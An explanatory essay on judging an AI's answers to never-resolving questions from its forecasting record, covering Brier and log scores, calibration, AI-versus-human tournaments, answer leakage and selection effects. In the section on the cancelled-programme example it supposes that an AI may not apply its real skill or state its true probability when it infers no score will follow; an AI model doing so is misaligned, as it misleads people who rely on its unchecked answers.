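# Using an AI's forecasting record to judge its answers to questions that never resolve

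## What a forecasting record is, and why some questions are never scored

A forecasting record is the set of probabilities a forecaster has given to questions about the future, together with the outcomes used to score them. Online platforms keep such records for thousands of people, and now for AI systems too. On questions that events later settle, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. But no event will settle many of the questions people most want answered, such as whether an epidemic would have been milder under a different policy, how likely human extinction is this century, or what we owe to people not yet born. An AI will answer these as readily as it will predict next month's inflation figure, and the person asking has to decide how far its good record on other questions is a reason to trust the answer.

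### How a forecast earns a score

Metaculus is a fairly typical platform for collecting forecasts from the public. Someone proposes a question, and moderators choose the best proposals and edit them until the text states what would count as Yes or No, and by what date. One question was whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. While a question is open, forecasters enter a probability and revise it as often as they like. Afterwards an administrator compares the outcome with the wording. Unemployment had dropped below 5%, so the answer was No. Settling a question by an observed outcome is called resolving it, and forecasts can't be scored until that happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same procedure as the ideal way to test an AI forecaster, but the wait can last months or years.

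The most common score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as those on the 0-to-1 scale that most people use today.

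The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if the forecaster is right (from −0.01 to −0.001), but if the forecaster is wrong, the score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, while the Brier penalty for the same forecast is 1 point on that question, from which the forecaster can recover. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the logarithmic score for very unlikely disasters for this reason.

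Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects its best score when it states the probability it actually believes. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six, which has a one in six chance, or about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% will average 0.72 points under the naive rule, while one who says 5% will average 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who says one in six does best, with an average penalty of 0.139, compared with 0.153 for saying 5% and 0.157 for saying 30%.

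A little algebra shows why this is no accident of the die. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. Its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating a probability other than *p*, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

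The part of the score that the forecaster cannot control is tiny for near-certainties and reaches 0.25 for a coin flip, so a forecaster can get a very good score by answering easy questions. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination, without showing how good the forecaster is at each. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and three of the ten events happen.

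| Forecaster | Given to the three events that happened | Given to the seven that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% each | 30% each | 0.21 |
| Boris | 60% each | 60% for two, 0% for five | 0.12 |
| Chloe | 90% each | 60% each | 0.255 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 30% of the events she called 30% likely happened. But she has no discrimination, because she knows only the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) and not which ones will happen. Boris is just as well calibrated, since three of his five 60% forecasts came true and none of his 0% ones did, and he can also identify many of the events that won't happen. Chloe discriminates perfectly, but her numbers are so high that she does worse than someone who says 50% to everything. Her fault is easier to correct than Anna's. Anyone who learned Chloe's habits could read her 60% as "almost certainly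 not" and get excellent forecasts, but reinterpreting Anna's numbers would not improve them.

Brier's own example has the same base rate, with rain on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095 (after halving), against 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found a problem similar to Chloe's. The probabilities tracked how often it rained, but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

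Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that anyone can look impressively calibrated by predicting with 50% confidence that a fair coin will come up heads. Ten questions are also far too few to establish either ability in practice.

### Why some questions never get a score

A question is unresolvable if its answer will never be observed, or will be observed too late to score whoever answered it. This happens for different reasons, some of which are easier to work around than others.

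The mildest obstacle to scoring is delay. Metaculus offers a question about the score the United States will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as a model of clear wording. That question is useless for judging a forecaster this year. Karger and colleagues observe that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve. The statistics needed to score a forecast may also change during a long wait. Open Philanthropy cites a 1967 forecast of how many Americans aged 14 and over there would be in 2000. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. For some of its questions, *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, measures how far an AI's forecast is from the latest human crowd forecast until the outcome is known. The justification is that crowd forecasts move towards the truth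 as the date approaches. That is reasonable for a question due next month but doesn't help much with one due in 2050.

Counterfactual questions can't be scored however long we wait, and neither can questions whose condition never comes true. Metaculus lets people forecast in pairs, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and whether it will rain tomorrow if today stays dry. Once it rains today, the platform annuls the second forecast, and nobody gets a score for it. Either forecast could have been scored, depending on today's weather, but Karger and colleagues say that claims about what a policy would have done, had someone adopted it, can never be objectively resolved.

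Some outcomes would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. A Metaculus user, jzima (2017), posed the best-known example, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* About 1,800 people have answered it, and the displayed forecast is 1%. Forecasters can only receive a score if the answer is No. The Brier penalty is then *q*², where *q* is the forecast probability of extinction, so a rule that is proper on paper favours answering 0% whatever one believes. One forecaster made this point half in jest, and commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, discussed whether anyone takes the joke seriously. One commenter argued that by 2100 the forecasters will be dead, the platform gone or the points worthless, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the prize. Another put the chance that a user will be alive, find Metaculus still running and still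 care at around one in ten thousand. Such a remote prospect of a score removes most of the temptation to cheat, but it also removes the reward for accuracy, so accurate forecasting depends on the forecaster's conscience.

Some questions can't be scored because their wording is too vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Open Philanthropy asks what accuracy would count as reliable. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Metaculus does not score questions that it closes as Ambiguous (the facts stay unclear) or Annulled (the facts are clear but the wording did not provide for them).

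Even careful writers can leave a question too vague to score. Open Philanthropy says most of its own forecasting questions are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely or would take far too much work to. Rewriting a question so that it can be scored can also change its subject. Metaculus replaced "When will the United States collapse?" with the *Freedom in the World* question, but a person worried about collapse would hardly feel that a freedom index had answered them.

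Questions about values and philosophy may have no outcome to check an answer against. Karger and colleagues imagine a society that spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids. How likely an impact is and how much the monitoring reduces the danger are factual questions. Whether a policy deserves some preference merely because it is already in place is not a factual question, and no outcome would settle it. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, thinks that several areas of philosophy, including ethics, have few objective standards of correctness, and that someone who had reasoned their way down a bad path might not see it as bad. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* similarly contrasts forecasting accuracy, which is fairly easy to check, with clarifying a concept, where it is hard to tell a real improvement from one that is merely satisfying.

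### From the record to the answer

Here is an invented case. A science funder cancelled a research programme before it had finished. The funder is now considering a similar one, and asks an AI whether the old programme would have succeeded. The AI has 400 scored forecasts behind it and a good average, and it answers with a probability. Nobody will ever observe what the programme would have produced. "Succeeded" is also vague until someone defines it, though the funder can at least repair that. The funder is tempted to reason that an AI with such a record is probably worth believing on this question as well. That inference needs three premises:

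1. The record shows real skill.
2. The unscored question calls for the same skill.
3. The AI applies that skill when no score will follow.

The premise about real skill can fail even for a long record. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. The first one takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, forecasters who say roughly 0% every year have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Even after 50 years with a single catastrophe, the two groups' Brier scores are nearly the same, averaging 0.0196 for those who said 2% and 0.0200 for those who said exactly 0%. The logarithmic score would give the second group an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe. A record of 400 forecasts about more common events is less exposed to this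 problem, so the funder needs to know what the 400 questions were about.

All 400 forecasts were about events that later either happened or didn't, and a forecaster can do well on those by knowing base rates and following the news. Estimating what a cancelled programme would have achieved requires a view about causes, which a good record on the 400 forecasts might or might not reflect.

The last premise applies only to unscored questions. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to state its real probability only when it expects to be scored. The funder's question contains the word "cancelled", so a capable AI can work out that there will be no outcome.

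People want to use an AI's forecasting record to judge its answers to questions that never resolve because, as Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues, avoiding reliance on AIs is becoming uncompetitive for more and more decisions, including work that is extremely hard to check. Others doubt that the record supports this because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues, some of that work has no clear evaluation criteria and humans judge it in systematically flawed ways, so an AI could do it badly without anyone noticing.

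## Reading an AI system's forecasting record

The evidence that AI systems forecast about as well as the best people comes from tournaments and benchmarks that differ in which forecasters they compare, which questions they use and when they make the comparison. Anyone who relies on a system's record needs to know which tournament or benchmark produced it, and how.

### Where AI forecasting stands

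FutureEval is a series of tournaments in which Metaculus sets AI systems, or bots, against ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

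On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened).

If the bots gave 50% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 60%, the bots score −18. An average of −0.26 is what the bots would get by saying 59.8% each time the Pros said 60% and were right. The gap used to be much larger:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
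|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

(The summer interval is approximated from the p-value.) The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be luck, but the one before it is too large to be luck.

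Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the comparison works. In spring 2026, 173 bots faced 327 questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The Pros answered a random sample of 100 of these questions, with three days for each. They could read and discuss each other's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their scores on the other 227 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through good luck on the shared ones. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus dropped one of the 100 shared questions as ambiguous, leaving 99 for the comparison.

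ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in past tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half by filling fixed templates from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value in a test of equal accuracy was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

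The superforecasters and the AI systems mostly answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs this calculation for the superforecasters. Thirty-nine of them gave forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. On those questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better). Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on later questions.

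The Metaculus Cup is simpler because people and bots compete on one leaderboard each season. It has only about fifty questions, such as who will win the next Nepali elections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, as de Neufville, who works with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

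### Leaked answers

A good score means nothing if the system could see the answers. All three contests above collect forecasts before the events, which is the safest arrangement. Many other published records come from backtests, in which researchers ask a system about events that have already happened and try to keep it from knowing how they turned out. (Training a model only on old text is a stricter version, which a later section takes up.)

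*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways that answers can leak to the system being tested. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 ask a system to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researchers already have an answer in 2025, it must be No. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

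Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. Even if every page is that old, the ranking reflects what became important later. Some pages are also edited later but keep their original date.

A model's training data may also run past the date its developer gives. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct mid-November date. They concede that it could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this problem. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which the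 Brier scores of models told to ignore what they knew differed by 52% from those of models that lacked the knowledge.

Questions written from later news reports have a subtler fault, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of yes/no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

The first thing to check in a record is when the system made each forecast. If it made the forecast after the event, the score is evidence about the system only to the extent that someone kept information about the outcome from leaking to it. For this reason, Metaculus distrusts claims based on backtests that AI systems match superforecasters, though it still finds backtests useful for developing a bot.

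### The comparator

Whether an AI is "as good as a superforecaster" depends on how the superforecasters made their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's human scores come from individuals who forecast two years ago, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasting services. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. FutureEval is better on this point because its Pros are a team and make new forecasts each season.

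The published numbers can also change when no forecast has. ForecastBench converts its adjusted scores to an index from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although all their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion, which depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of market questions. An AI's index from August therefore can't be compared with a human index from April.

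A large number of opponents can make a rank look better than it is. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, in the top 7%. But most of the people it beat had not taken part much, and among those who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it came 37th of 51.

It also matters which AI the record belongs to. The −0.26 in FutureEval is the combined score of ten different bots, most of them built by outside developers with their own search tools and procedures. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot that summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, and the best of Metaculus's own bots, which ran a standard model with a short prompt and a news search, came 18th of 173. A person who types a question into a chatbot is using something closer to that last bot than to the team of ten.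 The difference may not last long, since Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

### The question mix

An AI system's average score depends on which questions it was asked. In the ForecastBench question set that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates about whether violence would rise in a given place. Market questions lean towards American politics, sport and cryptocurrency prices.

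The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of them are really database questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Many are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. The price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions.

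The Brier score also gives some questions far more influence than others. Take a set with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but gives 50% on all the others. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events, but lowers its average score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The first forecaster scores 0.125 overall and the second scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Someone who used these averages to choose an AI for estimating the risk of a rare disaster would pick the wrong one.

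Breaking a record down by type of question can help. In spring 2026 the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Part of a lead on numeric questions could also come from how forecasts are entered. When the answer has to be a whole number, some bot makers gain points by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which people cannot easily do because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converts these questions to a fairer format when it notices. For someone asking how likely a cancelled programme was to have worked, the yes/no results are the relevant ones, because that is a yes/no question. Accuracy also varies by subject and by how far ahead the forecast is, which the next section covers.

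### Sample size

How many questions does it take to show that one forecaster is better than another? Suppose both answer the same questions, and we subtract one Brier score from the other on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of *s*, and the true average difference is *d*, the required number is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true difference of 0.01, *n* is 7.84 × 225, or about 1,760 questions, and detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many.

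Few records are that long. One paper that Metaculus reviews reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its AI and 0.0952 for a human crowd, on 177 questions. If the differences had the same spread as in the example, it would take about 54,000 questions to confirm a gap that small. With the fifty questions of a Metaculus Cup, only a difference of about 0.06 or more would be detected reliably.

FutureEval's intervals imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question in spring 2026. With 99 questions, the tournament had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points. It would have needed around 1,650 questions to have the same chance of detecting the 1.25-point gap it observed. So either side could be moderately better, even though the tournament found "no significant difference". The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger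 margins.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, which they often aren't. A system forecasting American politics in September 2024 could have assumed one winner of the presidential election and answered every other question to match, which would earn it a very good score half the time. A person who won a forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on each question. Even when nobody does this deliberately, the top system among many has usually had some luck. Results from a second period, with a different starting date, are the best protection against mistaking that luck for skill.

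The same problem arises when a benchmark tests hundreds of entries. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price that forecasters saw. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, appeared to beat that price, but about two would be expected to do so by chance alone. After correcting for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat the price and 442 demonstrably did worse. Dominus still takes the two seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

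Very unlikely events are the hardest case. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% on each of 300 questions, another gives 1%, and none of the events happens. Their average Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, a total difference of 0.03 over the 300 questions. A forecaster gains about as much on a single question by saying 53% instead of 50% about something that then happens, even though these two forecasters' estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Even if 1% were exactly right, it would take about 3,800 independent questions for the Brier score to show that the second forecaster is more accurate, with the reliability used above.

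The logarithmic score extracts more information from the same record of 300 events that didn't happen. If the true chance of each event were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, compared with 74% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about 15 to 1. But this assumes that the 300 events are independent. If the questions cover 30 countries, and the ten questions about each country always have the same outcome, the ratio drops to 1.3 to 1. Even with 300 independent questions, a single event would cut the ratio to about 1.5 to 1. An AI's long record of correctly predicting that nothing terrible would happen is therefore weak support for its particular estimate of a small risk.

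### What earned the score

A record can pass all these checks and still come from methods that don't work on the question at hand. For example, an AI that did well by consulting crowd forecasts or starting from base rates would have neither when asked whether a cancelled research programme, the first of its kind, would have succeeded.

Knowing base rates is a large part of ordinary forecasting. Two thirds of the yes/no questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved No. A system that used only this base rate and forecast 33% every time would score 0.22, instead of the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50%. Using the base rate for each kind of question helps much more. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Among bot makers who won prizes in autumn 2025, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated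 base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

This takes skill and is often the right approach. But the cancelled programme has no status quo to extend and no list of past cases to count, so the AI has to choose a comparison. It could compare the programme with others by the same funder, with others in the same field, or with everything that reviewers once found promising, and each choice could give a very different figure. A record on questions where the right comparison was obvious is little evidence that the AI can choose well here.

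Copying a crowd can earn an even larger share of a score. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would have had an index of 70.93 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher. Measured by Brier score, copying the price would have achieved about 85% of Cassi's improvement over always saying 50%. Cassi's system may have copied the price or found most of the same information on its own, and we can't tell which from the score.

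Experiments without the price are more informative. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. They score 68.1 with the price, less than if they had just repeated it. Without it, their score falls to 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. These models have no access to news, so a system with good search tools should lose less when the price is removed. But a system that can search may also find a price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market on US Federal Reserve decisions. The AI's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

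A system that scores well by copying the crowd's forecast can't do so on a question with no crowd. Only its improvement on the crowd's forecast could carry over, and even that might depend on having a good market price to correct. The most useful evidence would be forecasts the system made before anyone else had published one, or with market prices blocked from its searches. FutureEval at least hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though other public forecasts on the same subjects may be available.

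Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random part of an AI's error but not the systematic part. Metaculus's own bots answer each question five times and combine the answers, and most of the winning bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. Suppose an AI's answers to one question scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the best estimate from the available evidence is 30%. A single answer has an expected squared error of 0.02 against that estimate, half from the scatter and half from the systematic mistake. Averaging five independent answers reduces the total to 0.012, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 0.01, nearly all of it from the systematic mistake.

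Combining several answers to the same question reduces scatter just as much when the question will never resolve, so anyone asking such a question may as well ask it several times. Any systematic error remains, and it probably matters more on these questions because there are no past results to reveal it. Even a thousand similar answers are not evidence that the error is small. Combining different models helps if they make different mistakes, but adding weak models makes the result worse. In spring 2026, FutureEval teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

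Recalibration corrects a forecaster's habits after the fact. If a system has been too timid in the past, its developer can push its probabilities further from 50%. The usual method, Platt scaling, replaces each probability *p* with a new one, *p*′, using

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *a* and *b* are the values that would have given the best scores on past questions. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.3, for example, 60% becomes 63% and 90% becomes 95%. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions. That is larger than many of the gaps that people argue about. In the 177-question comparison above, the AI had a score of 0.0999 before recalibration, which is worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It came out ahead only afterwards, and nobody had recalibrated the crowd.

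The correction carries over only if the system is underconfident in the same way on the new question. An AI might well be too cautious about next month's news and too confident about what would have happened to a cancelled programme. A correction learned from its news forecasts would then make the second answer worse. Questions that never resolve provide no outcomes for fitting a separate correction, so the asker should find out whether the system automatically applies the one learned from its forecasts, and look at the probability before and after that correction.

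Most real questions come with a little more evidence than this one. The funder might have files on a hundred loosely similar programmes, or a few experts might have written down what they expected. Base rates and crowd forecasts then become somewhat useful again, and a record built on them becomes more relevant.

### Calibration without knowledge

Developers often offer a calibration chart as evidence that their system's probabilities are reliable, but such a chart can look perfect even if the forecaster knows nothing about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, including one that an opponent designs to make the forecaster fail.

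Randomising is essential because a forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be badly wrong. If the weather always did the opposite of the forecast, staying dry whenever the forecaster gave rain a chance of 50% or more and raining otherwise, it would never rain on the "70%" days and always rain on the "20%" days. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two numbers, and the weather has to be settled before the coin lands, the weather can't depend on which number is chosen.

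A simple version of the method uses only the forecaster's own past errors. The forecaster announces a chance of rain of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of times it rained after that forecast minus the number of times expected. Suppose the forecaster has announced 40% on ten days and it rained on five of them. The expected number was four, so the tally is +1. The forecaster has also announced 50% on ten days, and it rained on four of them instead of the expected five, so that tally is −1. Today the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

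| Today's weather | If the coin chose 40% | If the coin chose 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | The 40% tally worsens from +1 to +1.6 | The 50% tally improves from −1 to −0.5 |
| Dry | The 40% tally improves from +1 to +0.6 | The 50% tally worsens from −1 to −1.5 |

Whatever the weather does, the forecaster has an even chance of moving one tally toward zero and an even chance of moving the other away from it. These changes nearly cancel, so over many days the tallies stay small compared with the number of forecasts. When the two tallies differ in size, the forecaster uses a biased coin. It can always find either a suitable pair of neighbouring values or a single value whose tally is exactly zero, because the tally for 0% can never be negative and the tally for 100% can never be positive, so the sign has to change somewhere between them. In the long run the forecaster is calibrated to within about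 the spacing of its values, which it can make as fine as it likes, even though it has no information about the weather beyond past outcomes.

Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, showed that this problem affects a broad class of tests. If a test is fixed in advance and uses a finite amount of data, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing it, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. By randomising its forecasts in the right way, the ignorant forecaster also gets at least a 95% chance of passing, on any sequence of outcomes.

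The reason comes from game theory. The test can be treated as a game in which nature chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew how nature was choosing, even if the choice was random, it could state the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a game of this kind which player has to reveal their random strategy first. So there must be one way of randomising forecasts that passes 95% of the time whatever nature does. Working it out may be extremely hard, but it requires no knowledge of the weather.

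Even if an AI isn't keeping tallies like this, these results show that when a forecaster is tested alone, passing is weak evidence of knowledge if the test has to be fair to every honest forecaster. Comparing forecasters avoids this problem because it measures only which of them did better. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who states *q* will on average score (*q* − *p*)² worse than a rival who states the true probability *p*, and randomising can't remove that gap. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify which one it is, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

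Scoring discrimination helps for a similar reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, but the forecast is obviously more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

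FutureEval's head-to-head scores and ForecastBench's comparison with market prices are both comparisons of this kind, so the theorems weaken them only slightly, and much less than they weaken a calibration chart shown alone. But a comparison shows only that a system forecast more accurately than its rival on the questions they both answered. If the rival was a constant guess at the base rate, beating it is a modest achievement, and the asker should want to see how a good human team or a market scored on the same questions.

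## Comparing the scored questions with the one to be decided

An AI's forecasting record covers only the questions that were scored. Even a record that shows real skill can be misleading if those questions differ from the ones that are never scored, a problem known as a selection effect. The funder's question about the cancelled research programme could never have entered the AI's record, so it helps to know what kinds of question could.

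### How a question gets into a record

Question writers tend to start from the news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the questions. The agents produced 14,073 questions from 2,000 news articles and 500 notes on the revenue of large American companies. More than a third of the questions that survived later checks were about regulation or US government policy. Starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology, as the paper acknowledges, and is unlikely to produce questions about a research programme cancelled years ago.

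Many datasets also leave out questions that interest only a few people. For *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) collected about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites and kept 392. They first dropped markets with little trading, which are often about personal matters. One of their examples of noise is a question about whether the person who posted it would receive a large payment in a site's play money. Dropping such questions is sensible for a benchmark, but people often ask an AI about their own decisions, and hardly anyone would trade on those either.

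The wording of a scored question has to be precise. Bosse and colleagues' system kept a question only if AI checkers rated it "great" for both quality and clarity and were very certain that an AI could settle it later. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about 11% of the original number. Human experts reviewed 149 of these and still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. This filter mostly removes questions that depend on a loosely defined concept. Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI, and gives the "competence" of AI companies' measures as another concept that is hard to define.

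Questions are filtered more strictly when real money is bet on them. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They point out that because bets must be paid out, questions have to be worded precisely, and those that nobody could verify are left out. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes the questions less like many that people ask an AI.

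To be scored, a question also has to close soon. Bosse and colleagues asked for questions that would close by the end of 2025, about ten weeks after their AI agents did the research for the forecasts. ForecastBench includes some questions about dates up to ten years ahead, but they count only when those dates arrive. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system on ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025. The database questions among them had eight horizons, from a week to ten years, and only those at 7, 30 and 90 days had resolved by the following April. Readers of a benchmark's description should therefore check which horizons have produced scores.

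Questions that resolve ahead of schedule can distort a forecasting record. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within four years, and each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about five of the events have happened and those questions resolve Yes, but the rest can't resolve No until the four years are over. A forecaster who correctly gave 20% to all 100 now has a Brier score of 0.64 on the five resolved questions, compared with an expected score of 0.16 on the full set.

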